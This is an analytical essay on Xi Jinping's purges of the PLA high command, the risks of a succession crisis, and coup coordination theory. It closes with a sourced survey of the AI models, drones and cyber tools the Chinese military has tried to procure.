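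The official findings in September were more mundane. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the two men had formed "self-serving cliques", had been disloyal and dishonest to the party, and had taken huge bribes to help others win promotion. Selling promotions may be much the same offense as trampling on the chairman's authority. If Xi is supposed to approve every senior appointment, a deputy who sells promotions creates officers who owe their careers to someone else. Xu Caihou had done the same a decade earlier. *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) mentions speculation that Xi thought Zhang had gathered too much influence in the army. That seems the most likely explanation, although no evidence from the case is public.

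Claims that Zhang was plotting against Xi remain unproven. Xinhua's report of the findings mentions no coup plan, troop movement or espionage, though Zhang had also been accused of passing nuclear secrets to the CIA. Christensen calls the spying accusation "likely specious" but useful, since nobody can complain about the removal of a traitor. In 1971 and 1976 the winners publicly accused the losers of planning a coup, on poor evidence. This time the party has made no such accusation, but that does not rule out a plot, because admitting to one would make Xi look vulnerable.

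Rumors that Xi would have to resign had circulated for years before Zhang's fall. In *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, Wu (2025) judged a resignation highly unlikely because Xi seemed to face no serious challenge. Wu wrote two months before the investigation of Zhang, but nothing that has come out since gives a strong reason to disagree.

### Counting the purged and the missing

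The most systematic count comes from a database that Lin and colleagues published on February 24, 2026, at CSIS, a Washington research institute. It covers only generals and lieutenant generals, because there is too little public information about lower ranks. It lists 36 of them as officially purged since 2022. In 2025, for example, the party expelled nine and another six lost their positions.

The database lists another 65 officers as missing or potentially purged, which brings the total to 101. Lin and colleagues put an officer in this group if he missed important meetings he should have attended. At least 46 disappeared in this way in 2025.

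Absence is fairly good evidence of a purge. The official count runs well behind events, because an investigation can take up to a year and the party cannot finally punish a member of the Central Committee until the committee meets. But an absent officer may be ill, and some come back. Wang Qiang, who commanded the Central Theater, disappeared, probably faced an investigation, and then reappeared before Xi replaced him. It is safest to treat the 36 as a minimum for February 2026, and the 101 as a good estimate that contains some mistakes. Both figures are now out of date. The 16 officers whose expulsion the Central Committee confirmed in October probably include some of the 65. The Diplomat counted nearly 20 more full members of the committee, civilian and military, who were absent from that meeting, although the party had announced investigations of only three.

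The database is also the basis for the claim that the purges have affected about half of the army's leadership. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, counts roughly 176 senior posts. Six are the generals' seats on the CMC, 25 are one grade down and include the heads of the services and theater commands, and the other 145 are mostly deputy posts under those heads. He matched the 101 officers to these posts and found that about 52 percent of the posts had lost at least one holder.

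The 52 percent figure does not mean that half the posts are empty. Of 52 key positions that Lin and colleagues checked in February, 11 had a regular holder, 23 had an acting one and 12 seemed vacant, with no information on the other six. The figure also depends heavily on the missing officers, since the 36 confirmed cases alone would cover about a fifth of the 176 posts.

Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or reached that rank later, 41 were confirmed or suspected to have been purged. Xi promoted 35 officers to full general from 2020 onward, and 32 of them appear to have come under investigation. Of the other three, one had died and two had been promoted only in December 2025.

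### Nobody left like Marshal Ye

In 1976 Hua Guofeng relied on Ye Jianying, a soldier with enough prestige to keep the army quiet. Zhang Youxia was probably the closest thing to Ye in today's army. He had fought in a war, came from a revolutionary family and had placed his own people in good jobs. Two civilians fighting over the succession would both have wanted his support. One view of the purges is that Xi has removed everybody who could play this part.

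In The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), Char argues that the removal of Zhang's and Miao's protégés has further strengthened Xi's position. Eleven of the officers in the database were also purged after they had retired, which matters because retired marshals and generals were among the most prominent opponents of martial law in 1989.

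The newcomers will need time to build networks. An officer normally spends three to five years in a grade before promotion, and Fravel estimates that the purges have cut the pool of candidates for the top theater and service commands by more than a third. Xi will have to wait or promote people early. Joel Wuthnow, who already had doubts about Xi's control before most of these events, wrote in 2026 that the new generals might be less able to push back if Xi wanted a war. Presumably they would also be less able to push back over a successor.

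Zhang Shengmin holds the titles of a power broker, and if Xi died he would be the CMC's only surviving member. But he is a political commissar who has spent his career on discipline and personnel, and he has never been a commander. Zhang Chunqiao also had impressive military titles in 1976, and he did not think anyone would listen to him. Unlike Zhang Chunqiao, Zhang Shengmin ran the army's anti-corruption work for years, so he must know a lot of compromising information about officers who are still serving. That could make generals do as he asks, or make them want to get rid of him. According to the Associated Press, he still held a discipline post in October, though Xi had given the top job in that field to Zhang Shuguang.

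Some analysts think Xi is leaving seats on the CMC empty on purpose. Hung Yao-nan of Tamkang University told a seminar in Taiwan, according to the news site Newtalk, that Xi has people he could appoint but prefers the vacancies because they turn collective leadership into one-man rule. Asia Society suggested in January that he may be using the delay to vet candidates and break up patronage networks. The Diplomat argues that he has too few full generals to choose from and cannot risk appointing someone who then falls to another investigation. All of these explanations may be true, and for now the effect on the army is the same. Wuthnow judges that the CMC has stopped working as an effective decision-making body.

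The pattern of purges around the capital also suggests that Xi cares about loyalty there, though the evidence is slight. In the Southern Theater, more than 85 percent of the purged leaders were operational officers, who plan and command in war. In the Central Theater, which defends Beijing, only 25 percent were, so most of those purged were on the political side, which is responsible for keeping units loyal. Each theater had so few cases that one or two different decisions would have changed the Central Theater's figure a lot.

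John Culver expects the purges to produce an army that would obey in a repeat of 1989 without the opposition Deng met. This is plausible for senior generals, who now know what happens to people Xi distrusts. It is less convincing for officers who might refuse as Xu Qinxian did. An officer who belongs to no clique can still fear shooting the wrong people or being blamed for it, so purging cliques will not remove him.

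### What remains of the army's autonomy

Wuthnow argued in February 2025 that Xi had let the army police itself so that officers would accept his reforms. By then Li Shangfu and Miao Hua had already fallen, but He Weidong and Zhang Youxia had not. At first sight, events since then appear to refute Wuthnow's argument, because a leader who has removed most of his full generals does not seem to be respecting their autonomy.

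The army still polices itself, at least formally. The Central Military Commission's own discipline authority investigated Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, and military prosecutors now have the case. The new discipline chief, Zhang Shuguang, is a veteran of the army's anti-graft system. There is still no sign that Xi has sent in civilian auditors or inspectors.

However, the arrangement no longer seems to work as a bargain between Xi and his generals. Officers accepted the reforms and kept control of the army's internal affairs, but then the army's own investigators pursued them. Anyone who takes a senior post now knows that neither long friendship with Xi nor promotion by him offers much protection. The remaining autonomy mainly benefits the investigators, who decide whose records to open and what to report.

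Xi still learns about the army mostly from the army, which is the problem Wuthnow described, and the purges have perhaps made it worse. Christensen worries that new generals will tell Xi only good news, especially if their predecessors were purged for expressing honest doubts about readiness for a war over Taiwan. They would have the same incentive when reporting on loyalty, so the army could be less loyal than Xi believes, and he might have no reliable way to find out.

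### Grievances and gaps

On the opposite view, Xi's purges have made the army more dangerous. The Diplomat calls the military a vast interest group and warns that resentment builds in the ranks if the military has no voice at the top, even on policies that affect soldiers as well as civilians. Many officers have also lost a patron, and many more probably wonder whether they will be purged next.

That sounds reasonable, but there is little evidence of resentment. No group of retired generals is known to have written a letter, as two groups did in 1989, and no unit is known to have disobeyed. The Diplomat's point is about interest groups in general, and Zhang Shengmin's new seat on the Politburo partly answers it. The officers with the strongest grievances have lost their commands and probably their freedom. Their replacements have benefited from the purges, and the many acting commanders need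 Xi's favor to be confirmed. The mass purge of officers after Lin Biao's flight in 1971 met no resistance either.

Beijing presents the purges as entirely beneficial. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) celebrates the removal of "serious dangers" hidden in the party, the state and the military. Tian Shichen, a former defense ministry official who now heads a Chinese think tank, told The Straits Times that removing corrupt officers makes the army more cohesive. He denies that Xi has been concentrating personal power, arguing that the army has always been under the party's absolute leadership. But party doctrine now ties that leadership to Xi personally, which weakens Tian's argument.

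The vacancies have had effects outsiders can measure. In 2024 the army began large exercises around Taiwan three to four days after the events that provoked them, but in 2025 the delay was 19 days in April and 12 in December. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and the most complex kind stopped. Yet routine operations continued, and increased in most of the region. Lin and colleagues conclude that orders still pass down the chain of command and that acting officers can manage day-to-day work, but are unsure whether those officers could handle an unexpected crisis. By August many senior roles still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

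These problems matter more for an invasion of Taiwan than for a power struggle in Beijing. A guard unit can arrest a few leaders in an evening, however many posts in the Southern Theater are vacant. But an operation on the scale of 1989 would require someone to coordinate tens of thousands of troops from several formations, and the people who held the relevant jobs longest are gone.

### An heir without friends in uniform

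The strongest argument that Xi has created future problems is that his successor may have had no dealings with the high command before taking over. Earlier leaders made their likely civilian heirs vice chairmen of the CMC so that they could get to know the generals before commanding them. Xi joined in 2010, two years before he took over. He is now the only civilian on the commission, and analysts widely expect him to take a fourth term in 2027.

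A seat on the CMC would not solve this by itself, as the experience of Zhao Ziyang and Hu Jintao suggests. Xi might also want to keep the CMC chairmanship after giving up the party leadership, as Jiang did. Lin and colleagues think he could use the rebuilding of the high command to secure lasting influence over the army, in which case his heir would have the same trouble Hu had.

But the purges could also help an heir. Hu had difficulty because Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou had their own networks and years in which to use them. A successor who took over today's CMC would find five empty seats and one general in his late sixties, and could fill the seats with people who owed their posts to him. He would need time to do this, perhaps several years. In his first weeks he would command officers who got their jobs from Xi, hardly knew their new commander and had not had time to learn whether they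 could trust one another.

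## What could happen if Xi died or lost power?

If Xi died suddenly, his colleagues would probably agree on a new leader within days, and the army would obey the person they named. Autocratic governments usually survive the death of a leader, and Xi's colleagues would have strong reasons to stay united. The army would decide who leads only if they failed to agree and two of them gave it conflicting orders. That could happen on the first night, or years later, after the first successor had proved weak.

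Xi is 73 and has no designated heir. If he takes a fourth term in 2027, as analysts expect, he will be 79 when it ends. In *After Xi* (CSIS, 2021), Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette wrote that Xi had scrapped the presidency's term limits, declined to nominate a successor and dismantled power-sharing norms that dated from the 1980s. The 2022 party congress gave Xi a third term and still produced no heir. The high command has changed far more since then than the succession problem has.

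In *After Xi*, a Foreign Affairs essay with the same title as the earlier report, Jost and Mattingly (2025) argue that Chinese politics is moving from a phase in which Xi consolidated power to one that the succession will dominate. They describe succession as a dangerous time for any authoritarian regime, and give the example of the 2012 handover, when there were rumors of a coup.

The field of possible heirs recently shrank. On November 24, 2026, the party placed Chen Jining, a Politburo member and the party secretary of Shanghai, under investigation for suspected severe violations of discipline and law, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026). Chen had risen quickly under Xi, as CNA's *From rising star to investigation* (2026) notes, and he held the job Jiang Zemin had before becoming party leader in 1989. In *Xi Jinping’s Succession Conundrum*,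 Yang (2026) reports that some observers had seen Chen as a possible successor, and reads the case as a sign that a dictator cannot tolerate an identifiable heir. Yang may be right, but Xi has also purged many people whom nobody considered an heir.

### The first day after a sudden death

On a strict reading of the rules, nobody could give the army a new order on the day Xi died. Zhang Shengmin would be the only member left on the party's CMC, and he could not sign for the commission in Xi's place. The state CMC would have the same problem, since it also has only two active members including Xi, according to AsiaOne.

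The quickest remedy would be for the surviving Politburo members to name a new chairman that night. Officers would then have a party decision to obey, though a rival could still dispute it.

In the meantime, units would carry on with patrols and guard duty under their existing orders, much as they have during the purges. The trouble would start with an unusual order, such as one to bring a division into Beijing. A theater commander who received it would want to know whether Xi was really dead, who had met and what they had decided. The obvious person to ask would be Zhang Shengmin, so he might matter more as a witness than as a commander. A commander could have checked one officer's answer against another's when the commission had six officers.

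Unlike the rest of the army, the Central Guard, whose men are the armed force nearest to the leaders, would have an undisputed superior on the first night. Cai Qi, who controls the Guard's operations through the General Office, would still have his job.

A stroke could be harder to handle than a death. If Xi were alive but unconscious, the chairmanship would not be vacant, so his colleagues would have to remove him before they could replace him. Anyone who proposed this would be in great danger if he recovered, so his colleagues would probably wait. Meanwhile, the few people with access to Xi, perhaps a bodyguard, a doctor or an office director, could issue orders to the army in his name, and an officer who received one would have no easy way to tell whether Xi had approved it.

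### What happened when 79 dictators died

The best comparative evidence comes from Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*. They studied all 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012, and compared them with leaders who left power in other ways, such as coups, revolts and term limits. Their summary of the findings for Good Authority, a political science website, gives these figures:

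| | Leader died in office | Leader left another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

About ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year of the leader's death, and coups occurred in the same year as about five of the deaths.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this to the interests of the elite. A leader who dies in office has usually ruled for a long time, 16 years on average, compared with seven for other leaders. The people around him have chosen to support him rather than challenge him, and they owe their privileges to the system. When he dies, they unite behind a successor to keep those privileges. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution said that the chairman of the Senate should take over. The elite gave the job to the prime minister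 instead, and two months later the political system was still intact.

Part of the gap in the table exists because coups are one of the ways leaders leave office, so they will be more common in years when a leader left by some means other than death. The 87 percent figure is more useful on its own than compared with the 43 percent.

China may also differ from the average case. Highly personalized dictatorships, those without a strong party or military, collapsed after 22 percent of leaders' deaths, compared with 6 percent for institutionalized ones. China has one of the world's strongest ruling parties, but Xi has made many of its institutions depend on him personally, so its risk presumably falls between the two figures. Even if the risk were 22 percent, the party would most likely survive.

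But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz define a regime as the group in power and its rules for governing, so the succession after Mao's death in 1976 counts as a success. The party was still in charge a year later, although two of the four remaining members of its Standing Committee were in custody. The succession after Stalin's death also counts, although his colleagues arrested Beria within four months. The figures are good evidence that the party would outlive Xi, but weak evidence about who would lead it or what soldiers would do. Jost and Mattingly are also right to speak of peril, which doesn't contradict the study because the danger is mostly to particular people.

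Mao is the only CMC chairman since 1949 to have died in the post, so China has just one precedent for Xi dying in office. It suggests that the first successor may not be the eventual winner, since Hua succeeded Mao but lost power to Deng. The same happened in Moscow after Stalin died, when Malenkov led at first but Khrushchev won. A quick agreement in the week after Xi's death might therefore install only a weak compromise candidate, and the more serious contest would follow. The army would most likely be an instrument of party leaders in that first week, but it could well hold a veto in the later contest, as it probably did when Hua lost.

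### If Xi gave up the party but kept the army

Xi could instead hand the party leadership to a successor and stay on as CMC chairman, as Jiang did from 2002 to 2004. He could then watch his heir at work and still have the power to stop him.

The precedents are not encouraging for an heir who becomes general secretary while someone else chairs the CMC. Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang both fell while Deng was chairman, and Hu Jintao lasted but struggled for years to control the army. As long as the chairman and the general secretary get along, the chairman controls the army and holds the veto, rather than the generals.

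A handover that left Xi as CMC chairman would become dangerous if he and the new general secretary fell out. The general secretary convenes the Politburo, and with a majority he could ask the Central Committee to remove Xi from the CMC. He could cite Xi's own doctrine that one person should hold both posts. Xi could call the meeting improper and keep signing orders. The army would then have to decide whom to obey, which is the only way a planned handover could make it the arbiter.

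If Xi died a year or two into such an arrangement, however, the succession would probably be easier than after a sudden death with no heir. A general secretary would already be in place to call the Politburo together, and only one post would need filling.

Most autocrats avoid naming a successor because they fear that he will build up support and use it to unseat them early, according to Good Authority. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), an assessment for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, raises the same possibility for Xi. If he had to choose an heir late in life, people who now only pretend to be loyal to him might gather around the heir.

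A named heir might also make a coup less likely. Ambitious officials who expect to do well under him have a reason to wait, and when the leader dies everybody expects the same person to take over. Comparative evidence gives this some support, since regimes without a strong party or another established way of handling succession faced a greater risk of instability after a leader's death. But that evidence concerns institutions more than individuals, and we can learn little from it about the years before the leader dies. In China the heir has faced most of the risk. Liu Shaoqi, Lin Biao, Hu Yaobang and Zhao all fell from second place.

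Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* concludes that Xi is unlikely to choose a successor far in advance and will probably rule until he dies. It also expects the succession to be disorderly and unpredictable, because political networks will compete and people can manipulate the party's regulations. That forecast seems a little too pessimistic for the first few days, when the elite has the most to gain from looking united, but about right for the years afterwards.

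### Why officers back the side they expect to win

If other leaders tried to remove Xi, or if two people claimed his job, officers might have to choose a side. Their choice would depend heavily on what they expected other officers to do.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, built a theory of coups around this idea, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He rejects the common views that a coup is a battle, won by the stronger or more skillful side, or a kind of election among officers, won by the more popular side. Officers in Ghana who had lived through several coups told him that their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to end up on the winning side, for their own sake and their men's.

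Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that plotters therefore have to make officers believe that almost everyone in the military already supports them and that resistance is minor. This is why they try to seize the main broadcaster. Singh calls creating this belief "making a fact", and it can work even when the claim is a bluff, according to a review in Australian Outlook. Senior officers are better at it than junior ones because they have more influence over what others hear.

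In explaining why the Moscow coup of August 1991 failed, Torigian stresses the defense minister's fear of taking the blame, while Singh stresses the plotters' doubts about their troops. The plotters, who were hardliners, had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side persuaded the public and the army that the hardliners were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and that doubt, accurate or not, led them to call off the attack on the parliament. Both explanations can be true.

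Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the core of Singh's theory but thinks it leaves out too much. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the dataset starts in 1950, so it misses the Chinese coups of 1915 to 1937. Orbach adds two cases in which ideology limited what officers could believe. In July 1944, the German plotters assured their colleagues that the whole army was behind them, but the claim lost credibility once people learned that Hitler had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers seemed to be gaining support until the emperor, whom even they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down.

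Both cases suggest that a leader with enough personal authority can break up a coup just by being alive and able to speak. Xi is not regarded as divine, but party doctrine makes loyalty to him every member's duty. If he appeared on television on the evening of a coup, an officer would find it hard to believe that the whole army had abandoned him. His death would remove this obstacle to a coup, and no successor would inherit the same authority.

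Orbach also argues that controlling the news has become nearly impossible. During Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, rebels took a major television station, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone. China may be an exception because its authorities have far more control over the internet and the press than Turkey's did. Whoever held the propaganda system for the first few hours would therefore have a considerable advantage.

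### Ten commanders

A small example shows how much can depend on expectations. Suppose ten commanders are each deciding whether to bring out their troops for a new leader. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must move before he will. The first commander's threshold is 0, so he moves regardless. The second's is 1, the third's is 2, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for all nine others.

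The first commander moves, which is enough to make the second move. Once two have moved, the third does too, and so on until all ten have moved.

If the second commander is slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the first commander still moves, but nobody follows him because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. This small change in one commander's threshold leaves a single officer acting alone, whereas before the whole army moved together.

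The effect depends on where in the chain the change falls:

| Change to the original ten | How many move |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Second commander's threshold rises from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Fifth commander's threshold rises from 4 to 5 | 4 |
| Tenth commander's threshold rises from 9 to 10 | 9 |

An analyst who could interview all ten would hardly notice the difference between the cases, because the average threshold is 4.5 in the original and 4.6 in each of the others. Yet the outcomes range from unanimous support to a lone mutineer, and include an army split four to six. No outsider knows the attitudes of Chinese generals nearly that precisely, and the generals probably don't know one another's. The evidence therefore can't support a confident forecast of what the army would do in a crisis.

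A false report can have the same effect as a commander changing his mind. In the case where only the first commander moves, suppose the second hears a false report that two of his colleagues have already moved. He then moves too. Two commanders have now moved, which is enough for the third to join, and then all the rest follow. Within the hour, more commanders have moved than the report claimed. This is how Singh's "making a fact" works, and why AI systems that shape what officers hear could matter in a crisis.

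The example also helps explain why nobody followed Xu Qinxian in refusing orders in 1989. The commanders got their orders separately, so a general who would have refused if two others had already refused could not know whether they had.

Unlike the ten commanders, real officers can change their minds, have to guess how many others have moved, and have more than two options, including calling in sick. These complications make the result harder to predict. Xi has replaced dozens of commanders, and each replacement could make the army safer for him or more dangerous, depending on whose place the new man takes in a chain that nobody can see.

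### A challenge by other leaders

Ajirotutu and colleagues set out three possibilities in July 2025. Xi could remain dominant, be weakened as rival centers of power formed around him, or lose power altogether. They thought the first best described the facts, the second could no longer be ruled out, and the third was the least likely. His fall would take something like a health crisis, a carefully prepared Central Committee meeting, or a joint move by top officials, most probably from the CMC or the Politburo Standing Committee.

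A move from the CMC has since become much less likely. In the summer of 2025 it still had three generals. One of them, Zhang Youxia, was rumored to be the most plausible challenger, and Cai Qi was supposedly seeking his friendship. Zhang is now awaiting military justice, and the one general left on the CMC has no fellow general there to conspire with. Zhang's removal does not show that the rumor was true, but it does leave potential plotters with one fewer person to approach.

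Ajirotutu and colleagues also observe that no supreme leader of the party has ever been permanently ousted, while its second-ranking figures have fallen repeatedly. Hua Guofeng is an awkward exception, since he held all the top posts and lost them permanently. Excluding him on the grounds that he was never really supreme would reduce the pattern to the claim that leaders with great authority keep it.

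Plotters would first have to find one another. Party rules require officials to record and report their meetings, so a private gathering of leaders would itself look like factionalism. They would then have to deal with the Central Guard by winning over the General Office, as the plotters of 1976 did when they recruited Wang Dongxing, or by bringing in troops to overpower it. They would also have to keep Xi from speaking in public, for the reason Orbach gives.

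The army's role would depend on how Xi responded. If the Central Committee voted him out and he accepted it, the army would not need to act. If the Guard detained him, the generals could refuse to recognize the arrest, which would give them a veto much like the one Ye Jianying and his colleagues held in 1976. The plotters would need to be fairly sure in advance how the generals would react, and today it is hard to know which generals to ask. If Xi escaped and started giving orders, the army would have to choose between obeying him and obeying the people who had tried to remove him.

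Xi's purges may deter such a challenge or invite it. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models coups as a coordination problem among elites in which the winners purge the losers. Undecided elites then have a reason to join early, because waiting is also dangerous. In the model, selective terror protects a regime, but indiscriminate terror brings it down because obedience no longer keeps anyone safe. Almost all of the full generals Xi promoted in recent years appear to have come under investigation, which probably looks fairly indiscriminate to the officers next in line. Yet nobody is known to have moved against him. Insiders may understand a logic behind the purges, or frightened officers may be unable to identify one another as allies.

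Coups succeed about half the time. Capozza argues from the same model that this is because plotters wait until their odds are good enough to justify the risk of execution. The success rate hardly changes when attempts become rare. If Capozza is right, the absence of attempts under Xi shows only that nobody has yet thought the odds good enough, not that an attempt would fail.

### Two claimants

If two people each claimed to be CMC chairman, the army would certainly decide between them. Suppose half of the Politburo meets on the night of Xi's death and names a chairman. The next morning, the members who were not invited meet, declare the first meeting invalid and name someone else. Each man has a document, some well-known supporters and a reading of the party constitution that favors him.

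Both claimants would start calling commanders to offer them posts. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, leaders may not be able to win support in the army this way, because military professionals on the CMC recommend most candidates for promotion and the leader seldom picks them himself. But the essay described a CMC with a full set of generals. Today a claimant could promise commanders its five empty seats. He could also offer to confirm the many acting commanders in their posts. Those officers would risk a lot by backing the losing claimant, and would have good reason to join the winner early.

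Most commanders would probably try to wait. They would call people they trusted, ask their commissars what the party wanted, and watch the evening news to see which leaders appeared together. They would also learn from public pledges of loyalty, which are routine in ordinary times. If the commander of the Central Theater or the Beijing Garrison made one, others might follow within hours just because he had gone first.

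The army could arbitrate in this way without its generals meeting to weigh the candidates. On Singh's account, a few officers near the capital would guess who was going to win, and everyone else would then back that candidate, so even a wrong guess could come true. The side losing support would usually give up without much of a fight, because both sides would want to govern an intact country. Afterwards the Politburo would probably vote unanimously, as it did for Hua, and historians would have trouble finding any sign that the army had chosen the leader.

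A close split in the army, such as four to six, should worry people in Beijing because there would be no obvious winner for other officers to follow, and each side would have enough troops to think it might win. Chinese officers learn at school about the warlord era, when rival armies fought for control of the country. Their fear of repeating it may be China's best protection against such a split, because it gives each officer a reason to join whichever claimant is ahead, even one he dislikes.

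## Which AI systems does the army control?

The army controls its own drones, networks and cyber units, and it can run copies of China's publicly released AI models on its own computers. It does not control the companies that make those models, most of the country's computing power, or the police cameras that watch Chinese cities. There is good public evidence about what the army wants to buy, but much less about what its units use.

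On July 30, 2026, Xi told a Politburo study session that the army should make more use of unmanned technology and information networks and "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, 2026). The word "gradually" suggests he doesn't think the army has one yet. The PLA calls this effort intelligentization, which means building AI into weapons, command and support.

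### What purchase records can show

Most of what outsiders know comes from the army's purchasing notices. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests they describe had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so the army was probably experimenting. All the requests were unclassified, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests led to anything that worked.

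Even a signed contract is weak proof that the army has a working AI system. In February 2026 the army banned Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT company with 266 employees, from military contracts for a year because it had submitted false bidding documents. The company had clearance for classified work and had won some of the army's largest contracts for systems using DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI model. It also said that Xi had inspected its products three times, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a copy of an article in The Diplomat. Its systems may still work, but the army evidently has trouble checking what suppliers tell it.

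In June 2025, a spokesman for China's defense ministry rejected claims that DeepSeek helps the military, calling them "slander and smear", according to *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025). The army has kept naming DeepSeek in its notices since then, which makes the denial hard to believe.

### Unmanned forces

Most of the PLA's unmanned weapons would be irrelevant in a domestic crisis. The exceptions are those that could guard a compound, patrol a street or watch a crowd.

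Large reconnaissance drones are certainly in service, since Japan and Taiwan have tracked them near their territory for years. The army also showed unmanned aircraft, vehicles and submarines at its September 2025 parade in Beijing, but that doesn't prove ordinary units have them.

The army has tried to buy many smaller machines for guarding its bases. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a security system with more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones, and others for surveillance robots and robot dogs. A unit could use such equipment to guard a headquarters in Beijing as easily as a missile base. The army also asked for portable systems for making deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) to use in Tibet. One of these requests also included loudspeakers and drones that could broadcast to a crowd.

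Other requests were for ways to control many machines at once, including a system that could direct more than 80 aircraft over distances of more than 200 miles. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a request for a system that would use DeepSeek to command a group of unmanned vehicles. They also found requests for drones from DJI and robot dogs from Unitree, both civilian manufacturers.

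Some of the more advanced work appears only in research papers. Scientists at the army's National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-analysis model so that it could run on a drone and keep working after the drone lost contact with its base. Such a drone would be useful in a war, but headquarters might be unable to recall it once contact was lost.

There is no public evidence that the PLA has robots that could clear a square or arrest a Politburo member without soldiers.

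### Command and planning aids

A command aid gathers reports from many sources, displays them and suggests what to do. Many armed forces want such tools, but the PLA has a special reason: it does not fully trust its own officers' judgment. Its doctrine still leaves the decision to the commander.

Some of the requests concern events inside China. The army wanted software to predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. At least one request was for help planning responses to "major international and domestic events".

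The newest evidence comes from a report of November 20, 2026, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in Washington produced jointly with the House's select committee on China. The two committees investigated Chinese open-weight models, which are AI models that anyone can download and run because the developer has published the numbers learned in training. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) gives details of the military purchases they found:

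| Date of notice | What the army wanted |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM models, made by the Beijing company Zhipu, on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system", able to run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet access, to write software and build AI agents |
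| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and advise on treatment |

These notices show that the army wants commercial models on closed networks and the ability to switch between suppliers. They aren't evidence of a working command system, and the January servers were for development work, so that system was probably still unfinished.

A few models seem to be in use. In a January 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) said that PLA bodies had reportedly begun deploying DeepSeek internally. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found signs of pilot projects but said adoption was at an early stage.

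A team at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system built on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. Besides the system's speed, a commander would need to know how good its assessments are.

Some of the army's own experts have doubts about using AI. Cheung and Lau cite a paper from the army's artillery and air defense academy, which found that one DeepSeek model was too large for small unmanned vehicles and that a more compact one reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Those models date from around the start of 2025, so newer ones may have fewer of these faults. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviewed more than 100 articles from Chinese military journals and newspapers. It found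 that many PLA decision-makers were beginning to see that connecting AI across the whole force would be hard and might give an enemy new weaknesses to attack.

### Intelligence and cyber tools

The army already has skilled hackers and eavesdroppers, most of them in its Cyberspace Force, so AI would add to an existing capability. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks security threats, judged it very likely that the army and China's defense industry had built intelligence tools from Chinese and foreign AI models.

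Military researchers have also used American models to train their own. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found wide use of distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Beijing intelligence and cyber unit that wanted help with sensitive source code but could not trust an outside model with classified material. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and designed that model to run entirely inside military networks.

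GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and was far behind the best models when the paper appeared in 2025. The case shows that military engineers can train a specialized model for their own use, but not that they can build a strong general one.

The army also wants to use AI for hacking. The House committees found a July notice for a cyber range, a closed set of computers on which hackers can practice. The range was to use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick found the same two phrases in a notice from March 2025, so the army may have advertised one project twice or ordered two similar ones. The committees did not identify any real operation in which the army had used DeepSeek.

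People linked to a Cyberspace Force bureau that reportedly handles cyber espionage and intercepts communications visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The House committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits meant there was a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. They also reported that an American AI developer had tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September. The model could build complete hacking tools about as well as an American model that its makers had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The army could download the Zhipu model, so the visitors may have wanted something that isn't public, such as technical help or early access to the next model.

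Some of the tools the army requested could be used to watch people inside China, possibly including soldiers. One would screen the online activity of thousands of people. Another would score "personnel" by the risky websites they had registered on, such as gambling sites. Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians. The army also sought software to recognize leaders' voices in recordings, a library of material for making deepfakes, and several models for detecting them. Those tools could matter if officers had to judge whether a recorded order was genuine.

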